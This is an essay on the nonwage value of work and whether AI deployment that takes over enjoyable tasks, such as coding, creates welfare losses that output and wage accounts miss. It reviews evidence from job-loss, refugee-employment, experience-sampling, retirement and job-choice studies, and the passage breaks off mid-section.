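# Should AI deployment avoid displacing work that people find rewarding, and how could we tell?

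## What is the nonwage value of work, and what do accounts of automation leave out?

The nonwage value of work is everything other than pay that a worker gains or suffers from working, such as the interest or tedium of the tasks, the company of colleagues and the sense of being useful. Economists express it in money where they can, usually as willingness to pay, which is the share of pay a worker would give up to get or keep some feature of a job. It matters for AI deployment because AI systems now do a good deal of the writing and programming that some people chose their careers to do.

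In *The nature of my job has completely changed*, a November 2026 account, Smith (2026) describes a programming career spent getting paid to pursue a lifelong interest in writing code. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, now write the code. Smith writes the requirements, answers the agent's questions, reads the results line by line and tests them. This produces working code far faster, but four hours of it feel like six, and Smith reports "grieving what I've lost." Smith can't go back to the old way because teammates who use AI would ship much more. If Smith's salary has stayed the same, the usual measures would show higher output, steady pay and continued employment, but they would miss this loss.

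### Jobs, tasks and what people like about them

A job is a bundle of tasks, such as drafting reports. AI often changes the bundle without ending the job. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans describes a lawyer who no longer spends hours reviewing routine documents and so has more time to understand a client and test a strategy. AI changed Smith's job too, but by taking over the task Smith liked best.

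Automation means that AI does a task with little or no human involvement. Augmentation means that AI helps a person who remains responsible for the result. Both terms describe only who does what, so a worker can dislike being augmented. For example, AI has automated Smith's coding and augmented Smith's job as a whole, and Smith dislikes the arrangement. AI exposure, a looser term, is an estimate that AI could perform a task or greatly speed it up. People may still be doing an exposed task entirely without AI.

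A job amenity is any feature of a job other than pay that workers value, and a disamenity is one they dislike. Intrinsically rewarding work is a narrower idea. It is work that a person values doing for itself, because they enjoy it, find it meaningful, or both. A short commute, for example, is an amenity but does not make the work itself rewarding. Enjoyment is how an activity feels while a person does it, which is close to what the National Research Council's *Subjective Well-Being* (2013) calls experienced well-being. Meaning is the judgement that the activity is worthwhile.

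How meaningful people find their work often differs from how much they enjoy it. In *Nonmonetary Incentives and the Implications of Work as a Source of Meaning*, Cassar and Meier (2018) cite survey results from the United States and Britain in which people rate work as more meaningful than socializing or relaxing. But in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) review research on life with and without paid work and note that people often consider working unenjoyable. A questionnaire therefore has to ask about meaning and enjoyment separately. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) uses separate items to ask workers whether a task matters to their team's success and whether it leaves them "satisfied and content."

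Even one person can enjoy one job for several reasons. In *The Joy of Programming*, Rinaldi (2026) traces a love of coding to creativity and problem-solving, and finds that AI has made the creativity better and the problem-solving significantly worse. The variation across people is even wider. In *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (2023), the economist Daniel Susskind reviewed the research and found that the link between work and meaning is much less clear than people commonly suppose, and that it varies greatly among today's workers and over time.

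### What the usual accounts count

Economists mostly judge automation by its effects on output, prices, profits, wages and employment. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes several prominent studies that match measures of AI exposure or use to employment data. One used payroll records and found that employment fell among young workers in the more exposed occupations. Chan and colleagues conclude that this literature is primarily about output and employment and rarely covers the wellbeing of the people involved.

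*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a simpler test for a single task. The task counts as safe to hand to AI when the machine costs less than the wage (c_A < w) and a human can check the output for less than the task's budget (c_H < B). This test includes Smith's new job only as the cost c_H and leaves out what the checking is like for the person who does it.

Economists who want technology to favour workers can make the same omission. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) sort technological change into five categories and call only one, the creation of new tasks, unambiguously pro-worker, because it generates demand for new human expertise. This criterion mainly concerns the market value of skills. A technology could make checking AI output a scarce, well-paid skill and still leave Smith as miserable as before.

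### How work became a cost

This habit of counting goes back at least to *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), in which William Stanley Jevons, one of the founders of mathematical economics, defined labour as "painful exertion" undergone with a view to future good. Jevons did not think that all work hurts, though. He drew a curve showing that work is irksome at the start of the day, pleasant once the worker has warmed up, and then more and more painful. The worker stops when the pain of a little more work equals the pleasure of what it would buy. Because only the end of the curve is needed to find that point, Jevons wrote that the pleasant stretch, though "a net profit of good" to the labourer, "does not enter into the problem."

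Jevons was right to focus on the last, tiring quarter of an hour of work and set aside the pleasant part of the day, because he was asking how long people will choose to work. This is the wrong way to judge automation, because an AI system can remove a whole activity rather than just the end of the day. If that activity was the pleasant part, the worker loses the enjoyment that Jevons set aside.

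The economist Alfred Marshall thought that Jevons had missed the good that people get from developing and using skill. Marshall wrote that work "in its best sense" is the aim of life. Spencer (2025), in *Marshall's economics of work*, shows that he also thought much working-class labour of his day was degrading, and wanted shorter hours as well as better work.

Textbooks followed neither man and instead adopted opportunity cost, the idea that a worker gives up an hour of leisure for each hour of work. Spencer (2003), in *Love's labor's lost?*, blames Lionel Robbins and later Gary Becker for losing sight of the content of work. In the simplest version of this model, an hour of drafting and an hour of checking each take up one hour of leisure, and the model includes no other difference between them. Smith's story, in this model, involves no gain or loss to the worker if hours and salary stay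 fixed.

Juster, Courant and Dow (1981), in *A Theoretical Framework For The Measurement Of Well-Being*, started from the observation that people have preferences over how they spend their time. They used the term "process benefits" for the satisfactions people get from activities themselves, including paid work and housework, as distinct from what those activities produce.

Greg Kaplan and Sam Schulhofer-Wohl later tried to trace how Americans' feelings at work had changed over decades, in a study summarized by the Becker Friedman Institute. They averaged people's reports of how they felt at work in 2010, 2012 and 2013 by occupation, then applied those averages to the mix of occupations since 1950. Men had moved toward occupations with more stress and less happiness and meaning, while women had moved toward occupations with more happiness and meaning. Wage data would not show these changes.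 The method makes the large assumption that each occupation felt the same in 1950 as it did in the 2010s, and the economists call their results suggestive.

### Cassar and Meier's model of meaningful work

Cassar and Meier give meaning a term of its own in the standard equation for a worker's utility, U:

U = Y(w, e) + M(θ, x, e) − C(e)

Y is the benefit of income, which depends on pay w and effort e. C is the cost of effort, as in the textbook model. M is an addition to that model and depends on four features of the job, collected in x: its mission, the autonomy it allows, the competence it lets the worker use, and relatedness, or connection with other people. The weights θ, which vary between workers, represent how much a worker cares about each feature. In one survey Cassar and Meier cite, 53 percent of workers said a job where they could make an impact was very important or essential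 to their happiness.

M also depends on effort. In this model, meaning is a flow that arises only while a person is working, and in a meaningful job more effort yields more of it. In a repetitive, low-skill job, more effort adds almost nothing. M can be negative when work is so empty that it alienates the worker. A worker who hands the effort to a machine therefore also gives up the meaning that came from it, unless the remaining tasks produce their own.

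The best support comes from experiments that keep the task the same but vary its purpose. In one, people assembled Lego figures, and those who saw experimenters destroy each figure as soon as it was complete required 40 percent more pay to do the task. The sums were small and the setting artificial, so the percentage should not be generalized far, but the experiment does show that what happens to people's work affects how much pay they require. However, M combines pleasure and meaning, which were separated earlier, because using a skill usually provides both.

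### The accounting identity

Welfare accounting means adding up the gains and losses to everyone affected, in one unit, to judge whether a change is an improvement. For one deployment of AI, if it has no side effects on outsiders, the sum is:

welfare change = consumer gains + profit change + wage change + change in the value of the hours worked

In symbols, ΔW = ΔCS + ΔΠ + ΔE + ΔV. CS is consumer surplus, the gap between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay. Π is profit, including the AI supplier's, and E is workers' earnings. V is the nonwage value of the hours, and one can build it up task by task:

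V = Σ hᵢvᵢ

Here hᵢ is the number of hours the worker spends on task i. The value vᵢ is what the worker would pay, leaving wages aside, to spend an hour on that task instead of at leisure. For a task that people do only for the money, vᵢ is negative.

Accounts of automation usually leave out ΔV, the change in the nonwage value of work. When a pay cut becomes profit, the loss and the gain cancel out in the total, but no financial records capture the loss when the work itself gets worse.

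Suppose, with invented numbers, that a writer works 40 hours a week. She drafts for 25 hours, which she values at $4 an hour apart from her pay, and checks for 15 hours, which she values at −$6 an hour. V, the nonwage value of her work, is then $10 a week. Her firm brings in AI, and she now drafts for 10 hours and checks for 30, so V falls to −$140. Profit rises by $120 a week after the cost of the AI, readers gain $20, and her pay doesn't change. These first three terms add up to +$140, but including ΔV, which is −$150, brings the total to −$10.

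If readers and owners had gained $2,000 a week, the missing $150 would still have mattered to the writer but would not have changed the verdict. Leaving out ΔV also does no harm if she likes checking as much as drafting.

The case is trickier if pay can adjust. Suppose the writer can hold out for another $150 a week to stay, which economists call a compensating wage differential. The firm's $120 gain becomes a $30 loss, and it drops the plan without anyone having measured V. Full compensation can therefore correct the firm's decision. But the three-term sum is still wrong. It stays at +$140 because the extra pay only moves from the firm to the writer, and the sum counts her compensation as a gain.

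Counting the nonwage value of work is most likely to change whether automation is worthwhile when the machine is only slightly cheaper than the person. If an hour of a task costs $30 by hand and $29 by machine, automating it saves $1. But if the worker would have paid $4 to do that hour instead of the equally paid hour that replaces it, automating it causes a net loss of $3. Amounts of that size are plausible. In one survey that Cassar and Meier cite, the median science or engineering PhD candidate would give up 18 percent of base pay to be able to publish. Ignoring nonwage value can also lead a firm to reject a machine that costs $1 more than the worker, even though it may be well worth having if it removes an hour the worker hates.

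So the sign of ΔV depends heavily on what fills the freed time. CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) describes a desk at Cleveland.com where AI turns reporters' notes into articles and people check them. The editor who oversees the desk says reporters produce as many stories as before and have an extra day for reporting in the field. If the invented writer moved 15 drafting hours into interviews that she values at $8 each, V would rise by $60. But the editor has a stake in the experiment, and a reporter who went into journalism to write might value drafting and interviewing differently.

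A weakness of the identity is that it weights every dollar equally, whoever holds it. A well-paid worker who can afford to give up more pay for pleasant work therefore counts for more in the sum than a poor worker who cares just as much.

### Losing the job, the liked tasks or the sense of mattering

People who worry about AI and meaningful work may have any of three losses in mind, and each enters V differently.

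When a worker loses the job, every hᵢ falls to zero. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, calculates that the payment needed to make someone willing to leave a job for good equals the salary plus (N_W − N_NW)/α. Here N_W is the intrinsic, social and status value the person gets from working, N_NW is the corresponding value they would get outside work, and α converts the difference into money. If N_W is larger, replacing the whole salary still leaves the person worse off. In Jacobs's survey of four countries, a fifth of workers would stay in their jobs even if offered 120 percent of their salary to leave. Losing a job involuntarily is worse than choosing to leave, so the identity needs a correction. It sets the value of an hour of leisure at zero, but an hour of unwanted unemployment may be worth less than that.

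When AI takes over the tasks a worker likes, total hours can stay the same while the mix shifts toward tasks with low nonwage value (vᵢ), as happened to Smith.

Even if the hours and the mix stay the same, vᵢ itself can fall. This could happen to a translator who knows that a translation system could do the job as well, even though her employer has never bought one. Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, models workers who care about producing something useful and also about the difference their own performance makes. In the model, a capable machine reduces that difference even if nobody ever uses it, though the work remains just as useful. Gans calls the resulting loss a "meaning externality" when it falls on workers and the machine's developer does not pay for it. This modeled result applies to actual translators only to the extent that they care about being needed.

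Evidence about one of these losses is a poor guide to the others. Chan and colleagues report that unemployed people's day-to-day mood often holds steady while their satisfaction with life drops. Smith has nearly the opposite problem, because the working day itself has got worse. A guaranteed income or job would do little about that, since Smith already has both.

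## What do people lose besides income when they stop working?

Researchers have studied job loss for much longer than they have studied the loss of pleasant tasks within a job. In the early 1930s, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and two colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian town whose factory had closed. One woman told them that she longed to return to the factory, only partly for the wages, and that alone at home "one isn't really alive."

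Jahoda later described five "latent" benefits that such people had lost besides pay, benefits that come with a job whether or not anyone is looking for them. A job structures the day, brings people into contact with others outside the family, ties them to purposes larger than their own, gives them a status and keeps them active. Enjoyment isn't on the list, and a fairly tedious job could supply all five.

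The list is hard to test because people who lose a job usually lose income at the same time, and people who are already unwell are more likely to lose their job.

### Losing a job

Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann (1998), in *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?*, used survey data that followed the same working-age German men for years, and held income fixed statistically. Becoming unemployed lowered the men's satisfaction with life far more than the accompanying loss of income did. Bryson and MacKerron (2013), in *Are You Happy While You Work?*, cite later research in which people adjusted to most changes in their circumstances but recovered from unemployment only when it ended.

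The US Council of Economic Advisers argues in *Work Means More Than Making a Living* (2026), chapter 9 of the Economic Report of the President, that work itself prolongs life and makes people happy. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) warns that the Council's report will predictably support the administration because political appointees lead the Council, though they also have academic reputations to protect.

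The chapter relies heavily on a study of mass layoffs by Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter. Laid-off workers at first had death rates 50 to 100 percent higher than expected, and their estimated loss of life expectancy is 1 to 1.5 years, which the Council values at $300,000 to $500,000 per worker. Since whole plants were closing or shrinking, ill health is unlikely to have caused most of these job losses. But the layoffs also cut people's earnings, and Sullivan and von Wachter found larger rises in mortality among workers whose earnings fell more. The Council points to similar results from Sweden and Denmark, where the state provides healthcare, and concludes that job loss does its harm through psychological and social channels. The Nordic results show that lost medical cover can't fully explain the harm, but lost income remains a plausible cause. The same chapter mentions wage penalties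 of 15 to 20 percent that persist after some displaced workers find new jobs.

The Council also used the Health and Retirement Study, which surveys about 20,000 older Americans every two years, to compare people who became unemployed with people who kept working. Depression scores rose right after the job loss, by as much as 0.35 points on an eight-point scale, and stayed higher for at least six years. Loneliness grew more slowly and was still higher after ten years.

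The Council then estimated the cost of the depression in dollars, using an earlier study's estimate that diagnosed depression and anxiety cost a person about $60,300 a year in lost welfare. It assumed that a diagnosis corresponds to a score of 4, which is 2.5 points above average, and so valued each point at about $24,500. At that rate, the peak rise costs about $8,500 a year, and the whole episode costs about $51,000 in present value.

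This is a useful attempt at an estimate that welfare accounting needs, but I would not add it to the total. The calculation assumes that a third of a point of extra sadness can be valued at a fixed fraction of the cost of a clinical illness, and there is no particular reason to think so. It also compares people who lost their pay with people who didn't, so some of the $51,000 reflects distress about money, and adding it to lost wages would count part of the damage twice.

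### The same money with and without a job

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) used an experiment to separate the effects of work from those of income. They ran it in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh, where the law bars refugees from formal employment. Only 11 percent of their sample had worked in the previous month, and 78 percent screened as depressed.

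They recruited 745 adults, about a third of them women, and randomly assigned blocks of the camps to one of three groups for eight weeks. Everyone answered a short weekly survey. The control group received 50 taka a week for this, about 60 US cents, and the cash group received 450 taka. The work group also received about 450 taka a week, but as wages. About three days a week, the workers walked around their block four times a day and marked on picture sheets what fifteen of their neighbours were doing. This took about two and a half hours per working day.

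The main outcome was an index combining depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, and feelings of control and stability. The job raised it by 0.21 units compared with the control group. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The severity of depression among the workers fell by 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 in an earlier year-long programme that gave Rohingya mothers 44 weekly counselling sessions. The workers also did better on tests of memory and arithmetic, where it is hard to score higher just to please an interviewer.

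At the end, Hussam and colleagues offered the workers a surprise extra week and asked them for the lowest wage they would accept, under rules that made the answer binding. About 70 percent would work for nothing. The researchers then offered these people 200 taka, slightly more than the average participant's savings, to answer a brief survey instead of working. Most still chose the unpaid job. They made up 55 percent of the whole work group, although the paper's abstract gives the share willing to forgo cash as 66 percent. Nearly all of those who had wanted the extra week turned up and did the work.

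Of the benefits Jahoda described, the clearest change was in status at home. The job raised workers' ratings of their own value to their family, mostly among men, whose ratings seemed to fall if they received cash without work. The researchers also gave a random subset of workers a calendar with their working days marked on it, but this extra structure had no effect on well-being. Workers had only about half a conversation more per day than people who got cash, and the increase came on their days off. People who had been more idle beforehand didn't gain more. Apart from the calendar, the researchers did not vary these features at random, so the results are only clues, but they make it less likely that the job helped mainly by filling time.

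A larger experiment in the same settlement complicates the earlier findings. Hsu, Hussam and colleagues (*The Household at Work*, 2024) enrolled 2,513 married couples for six weeks, offered one spouse the job or the cash, and added a group who did the same job without pay. The gains below are measured on each study's own well-being index, relative to its control group.

| | Paid work | Cash only | Unpaid work |
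|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 0.21 | 0.06 | not tested |
| Second experiment, men | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Second experiment, women | 0.08 | about 0.04 | 0.01 |

Paid work still had the larger benefit, but its advantage was about half as large as before, and unpaid work did almost nothing for the person doing it. This counts against reading the first experiment as evidence that refugees valued the activity so highly that the wage hardly mattered. Perhaps the people who volunteered for an extra week still felt like employees after eight weeks of wages, whereas the unpaid group had never been employees. Or they may have hoped that goodwill would bring another job, although the researchers had told them it wouldn't. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from being paid for doing something productive. That may be right, but their data can't rule out that it is just the sum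 of the separate benefits of the cash and the activity (p = 0.278).

If they are right, pay and the nonwage value of work are harder to separate than the accounting identity implies. Workers use their wages to buy things, but they and their families also see those wages as a sign that somebody thought the work worth paying for.

A job can also affect the worker's spouse. Wives of men who got the job gained about 0.10 on the index, as much as the men did, while husbands of women who got it gained nothing. *The Impact of Employment on Partnerships* (Hsu, Hussam and colleagues, 2025) reports that wives of employed men were also 30 percent less likely to say their husband had physically threatened them in the past month. Unpaid work and cash reduced this kind of abuse too, so the job itself may not be the cause. Still, a welfare calculation based only on workers' own answers would miss these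 effects on their spouses.

These results don't generalise easily. Hussam and colleagues caution that they tested a part-time clerical job with an undemanding employer, among displaced people with very little else to do. A laid-off accountant in Leeds has other options and may have had a more demanding employer. I would also hesitate to use the experiments to support work requirements for public benefits, as the Council does with its own evidence. The new US rules require some adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to complete 80 hours of activity a month. The refugees who benefited had wanted the job and were paid for it, while those who did it unpaid gained very little.

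### How work feels at the time

None of this shows whether people like the hours they spend working. Psychologists have tried to find out by interrupting them.

Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre (1989), in *Optimal experience in work and leisure*, had 78 adult workers report on their experience at random moments for a week. They were studying flow, a state of absorption they expected when a task is demanding and the person has the skill for it. The great majority of moments of flow came at work. The Council takes the study to mean that people were happier while working than in their free time, and writes that people find more fulfillment "in Monday morning than Saturday afternoon."

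Bryson and MacKerron found nearly the reverse. They used Mappiness, a phone app that signalled people in Britain at random times and asked how happy and relaxed they felt and which of 40 activities they were doing. They had about 1.3 million responses from nearly 21,000 people with jobs. On a 100-point scale, people were about 8 points less happy and 12 points less relaxed when working than the same people were at other times. Paid work ranked below every other activity except being ill in bed. App users were younger and richer than the population, and if they also had better jobs, the typical British worker may feel worse at work than they did.

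Bryson and MacKerron describe a similar result from an earlier study that didn't use an app, in which 909 women reconstructed the previous day episode by episode. Work ranked second to last for positive feelings, just above commuting, and highest of any activity for negative feelings. Time with the boss was especially bad.

The two camps mostly disagree because they asked different questions. Engeser and Baumann (2014), in *Fluctuation of Flow and Affect in Everyday Life*, point out that Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre did not measure flow directly. They inferred it whenever a person reported both more challenge and more skill than was usual for that person, and work is where most people meet challenges. Engeser and Baumann instead asked 100 German employees about flow and about happiness, seven times a day for a week. On seven-point scales:

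| | Flow | Happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 5.28 | 4.92 |
| Active leisure, such as sport or seeing friends | 5.20 | 5.45 |
| Passive leisure, such as television | 4.33 | 5.24 |

People were more absorbed but less happy at work than when watching television. Engeser and Baumann report that in the 1989 data, positive feelings and satisfaction did not differ between work and leisure, and people at work more often wished they were doing something else. In *Finding Flow*, a 1997 article for general readers, Csikszentmihalyi himself wrote that adults tend to be less happy than average while working. The Council treats a finding about absorption as a finding about happiness, and doesn't mention the British study in its chapter.

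The comparison also favours leisure because people can usually drop a hobby when it bores them, but they have to stay at work. The leisure that gets recorded is therefore leisure they still wanted to be doing. All these respondents also had jobs, so their answers show how free time feels to employed people, which may be quite different from how it feels to someone who has been looking for work for months.

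Averages for "work" combine very different jobs. Besides the differences between men and women already described, Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl estimate that American workers overall have moved since 1950 into jobs with less pain, tiredness and sadness but more stress. The Becker Friedman Institute notes that the decline in meaning among men was concentrated among the less educated. Work may therefore have become less meaningful for one group even when a study finds it tolerable on average.

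### Retirement

Retirement seems a cleaner test than unemployment because most people expect it and have a pension. The Council relies on research by Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore, who studied deaths around the age of 62, when Americans can first claim Social Security pensions. About a third of people claim immediately. Mortality jumps by 2 percent at 62, mostly among men. The Council attributes the whole jump to the third who stop working, and estimates that their risk of death rises by 6 percent.

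The jump is hard to attribute to another cause, because nothing else obvious happens to everyone at 62. The 6 percent figure is less certain, because claiming a pension and leaving work are different decisions, and some people claim without having had a job to leave. Even if the figure is right, it applies to people who retired as soon as they could claim a pension, many of whom may have had poor health or bad jobs.

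Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Does Retirement Improve Health and Life Satisfaction?*, Gorry, Gorry and Slavov (2018) found that retirement improved people's life satisfaction, mental health and reported health. They used the Health and Retirement Study, as the Council did, and relied on the ages at which people became eligible for pensions to separate the effects of retirement from those of the illnesses that cause it. Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, cites research in which lower-income workers gained a sense of purpose when they retired.

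The findings on mortality and satisfaction can both be true. A little over one in a hundred American men die in the year after turning 62, so a 6 percent rise means less than one extra death per thousand retirees. That is a serious harm, but most of the thousand could still enjoy retirement.

The Council's own retirement results are harder to reconcile with those of Gorry and colleagues. It found that depression begins to rise before people retire and keeps rising slowly afterward, and it attributes the early rise to workers sensing what they are about to miss. A simpler reading is that people who are becoming depressed or ill decide to retire. Loneliness showed no such early rise, and the Council concluded that workers underestimate how much they will miss their colleagues. Since the Council's argument could accommodate either pattern, the results don't give it much support. I'd give more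 weight to the study that used pension eligibility.

People who stop working may still lose some mental sharpness. The Council cites a study of British civil servants whose verbal memory declined about 38 percent faster after retirement than before. People can be content while their memory declines, so a satisfaction survey might not detect it.

Studies of layoffs are probably a better guide than studies of retirement to what someone loses when AI puts them out of work at 45. Retirees have an accepted place in society and have often chosen when to stop working.

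### How many hours the benefits require

The refugees' job took about seven and a half hours a week. If that is enough to produce a measurable gain, people may need far less than a full-time job to get the latent benefits of work. Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in British data. *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone* followed about 71,000 people of working age and found that the mental health gains from moving into paid work appeared at eight hours a week or less, and that longer hours added little.

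This suggests a change to the formula for V, the nonwage value of work, which so far counts only the hours spent on each task (hᵢ) and their value per hour (vᵢ). Having a job at all seems to be worth something extra, which one can call F:

V = F + Σ hᵢvᵢ

Unemployment destroys F. The phone surveys are mostly evidence about vᵢ, and they suggest that, on average, people would enjoy themselves more doing something else. Someone can therefore be very glad to have a job and still wish to be elsewhere at most moments while working.

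F, the non-income benefit of having a job, isn't really fixed. In the first refugee experiment, workers' well-being was about 0.1 standard deviations lower for each day since they last worked, so the experience of working seems to matter as well as the title. But if most of F comes from the first day or so of work each week, AI that shortens everybody's hours would do much less damage than AI that removes the same number of hours by laying some people off. Volunteering or other pursuits might supply F without any job, but the early evidence from the unpaid refugees is discouraging.

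### Keeping the job and losing the good part

Most of this evidence is about F and has little bearing on a programmer like Smith, who has kept the salary, the colleagues and the status but lost the coding. The refugee experiments involved work that few people would choose, such as spending mornings counting how many neighbours were napping. If anything, they suggest that a job can do people good even when its tasks are unattractive.

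Engeser and Baumann provide the closest evidence on individual tasks, because they recorded what people were doing at work. Happiness averaged 4.98 during the main work of the job and 4.75 during routine work such as sorting the post. Flow, or absorption in the task, differed more, at 5.40 against 5.01. If a machine took over an employee's main work and left only the routine work, these averages suggest that the employee might lose more flow than happiness.

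That is a guess based on people who were moving between tasks within jobs they still had. "Core work" also covers both a musician's playing and a technician's data management, so the category doesn't help us decide which of them would mind losing it. A quarter of a point of happiness on a seven-point scale has no obvious monetary value, so nobody can compare it with the savings from the machine.

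## How much pay will people give up for work they enjoy?

Economists can value a better job in money by measuring how much pay people will give up for it. They can compare wages across jobs, offer people a choice between jobs, or track which jobs workers move to. Most of this research values conditions such as schedules and physical strain, and only a little of it comes close to measuring the value of the pleasure or meaning of the work itself.

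### Comparing wages across jobs

If two jobs need the same skills and one is unpleasant, the unpleasant one should pay more, because otherwise nobody would take it. Economists call this difference in pay a compensating wage differential. They try to estimate it by measuring how pay varies with job features across many workers, holding education, age and similar factors fixed.

People with more valuable skills tend to get both better pay and nicer work. Surveys record only some of those skills, so comparing wages across jobs can make it look as if bad conditions lower pay and good ones raise it. *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States* (Maestas, Mullen and colleagues, 2019) made this kind of comparison for a representative sample of American workers. The implied prices of working conditions often had the opposite sign from the values that the same workers revealed when choosing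 between hypothetical jobs. Wages also depend on what a pleasant feature costs the employer to provide, so even a comparison of equally skilled workers wouldn't isolate how much they like it.

Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) avoided the skill problem by comparing the job offers each biologist received, so the scientist's ability was the same in every comparison. Offers that allowed more scientific research and publishing came with lower pay. This fits Cassar and Meier's example of PhD candidates who would give up pay to be able to publish. Many scientists love research, so this is about as close as wage data come to measuring how much pay people will give up for enjoyable work. But publishing also builds a reputation that may raise a scientist's later pay, so some of the pay they give up could be an investment.

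### Offering people a choice of jobs

Maestas and colleagues relied mainly on a choice experiment. They asked each of 1,815 working Americans aged 25 to 71 to choose between two imaginary jobs ten times. In most rounds, both jobs were versions of the person's own job, with pay and two other features varied at random. The researchers told people to assume the jobs were otherwise identical. Because good conditions and good pay were paired at random, workers' skills could no longer distort the result.

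The arithmetic is fairly simple. Suppose a worker gets utility b·ln(wage) from a plain job and b·ln(wage) + g from a job with some attractive feature. Here b measures how strongly pay sways the worker's choices and g how strongly the feature does. If s is the share of pay that the worker would give up for the feature, the two jobs are equally good when

b·ln(w) = b·ln(w(1 − s)) + g

and solving for s gives

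s = 1 − exp(−g/b)

With b = 4 and g = 0.4, g/b is 0.1 and s is about 9.5 percent. Someone earning $1,000 a week would give up about $95 of it.

Researchers infer b and g from many choices at different pay gaps. In the standard model, the share of people who pick the job with the feature is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is that job's advantage in utility. With the same invented numbers, 60 percent would pick it at equal pay, 50 percent if it paid 9.5 percent less, and 38 percent if it paid 20 percent less. The 9.5 percent is therefore the pay cut at which the group splits evenly, and some people in it might not give up any pay for the feature.

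These are the main estimates from the American experiment:

| Feature | Compared with | Share of pay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days of paid leave | No paid leave | 23.0% |
| Moderate physical activity | Heavy physical activity | 14.9% |
| Setting one's own schedule | No control over the schedule | 9.0% |
| Working alone | Working in a team and being judged as a team | 8.4% |
| Training in transferable skills | No such training | 5.1% |
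| Relaxed pace | Fast pace | 4.4% |
| Option to work from home | No such option | 4.1% |
| Frequent chances to benefit society | Occasional chances | 3.9% |
| Independence in how to do the work | Well-defined tasks | 3.8% |

Maestas and colleagues add these up and report that moving from the worst job to the best is equivalent to a 56 percent wage increase, but their formula implies a larger effect. A person earning $1,000 in the worst job would accept about $440 in the best one, so someone earning $440 in the best job would need a raise of more than 100 percent to be equally happy in the worst. The total also extrapolates well beyond the experiment, in which no job paid less than three quarters of the person's current wage.

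Most of the 56 percent comes from paid leave and lighter physical work. Only the last two rows have much to do with whether the work is rewarding in itself, and combining them with the same formula gives about 7.5 percent of pay. This may be too low. The researchers merged "never" with "occasional" chances to benefit society, so the experiment didn't measure how much pay people would give up to do useful work instead of useless work. They also never offered anyone a job with more enjoyable tasks.

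These percentages apply to whole jobs, but the formula for V, the nonwage value of work, needs a value for each hour of each task. The average wage in the sample was $29.92 an hour, so 3.9 percent is about $47 in a 40-hour week. If a worker can benefit society only during the ten hours a week they spend with clients, each of those hours has a nonwage value of about $4.70. The $4 an hour that the hypothetical writer placed on drafting is not far-fetched, although the experiment doesn't show how the value is divided among tasks.

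How much pay people would give up also varies widely. Workers with a college degree would give up 5.8 percent of pay for independence, while those with no college experience would give up almost nothing. People who already control their schedules value that control at 10.6 percent of pay, about four points more than people who don't. Maestas and colleagues found the same pattern for independence and for frequent chances to benefit society. Habit may explain some of this, but people also seek out jobs that suit them. The people who lose a task to AI are the ones now doing it, and they probably like it more than the average worker would, so the average value would understate their loss.

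Other choice experiments mostly measure how much schedules matter to workers in terms of pay. Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais varied the terms of real jobs for applicants to a call centre. On average, applicants would accept 20 percent less pay to avoid a job in which the employer controlled the schedule, and 8 percent less to work from home. In *Balancing the rota*, an experiment with registered nurses, respondents needed about 29 percent more pay to work only nights instead of only days. These differences are large, but they reflect concerns about sleep and family life rather than enjoyment of the work, since a nurse who demands extra pay for nights may love nursing.

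*Job preferences of master of public health students in China* came a little closer to measuring how much pay people would give up for meaningful work. Students in the experiment would give up about 627 yuan a month for a job with high rather than low "work value", about half of the 1,246 yuan they would give up for good rather than poor career prospects. "Work value" could cover prestige as well as usefulness, so this is weak evidence about either.

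### Watching where workers move

When people keep leaving one firm for another that pays less, the second firm presumably offers something else they want. In *Ranking Firms Using Revealed Preference* (2018), Isaac Sorkin used American administrative records to rank employers by the flow of workers between them, adjusting for layoffs and for how heavily each firm was recruiting. He estimated that compensating differentials, which are differences in pay that offset better or worse working conditions, account for over half of the variation in earnings due to differences between firms.

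The advantage is that these workers actually took the lower pay. But a move reflects a preference for a whole employer, including its location, hours and managers, and the records don't show how much the tasks themselves mattered. People also move because a partner has found work elsewhere, or stay because they never hear about a better opening.

Workers also can't show that they dislike AI tools by changing jobs if every employer in their trade adopts the same ones. Smith, the programmer who misses writing code, might gladly take a pay cut to write it by hand, but this would appear in job-move data only if some firm still offered such a job.

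Changes in people's jobs can also help check their survey answers. Maestas and colleagues went back to their respondents three years later. Among people who originally had a relaxed pace at work, those who kept it had valued it at 8.4 percent of pay, while those who lost it had valued it at only 1.1 percent. For working from home, the figures were 9.8 and 4.4 percent. The answers therefore seem to reflect real preferences. But the evidence was weaker for all the features together (p = 0.063), and among people who began without a feature, the stated values generally didn't predict who would later get it.

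### Asking people what it would take to quit

Jacobs surveyed people about how much money would persuade them to give up their jobs altogether. The survey was run with the polling organisation More in Common in June and July 2026, and supported by Google DeepMind, with which Jacobs is affiliated. It covered 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, of whom 7,106 were in the workforce. Jacobs asked these workers whether they would quit their job in return for a guaranteed income, starting at 60 percent of their salary and rising in steps of ten points to 120 percent, with their benefits preserved.

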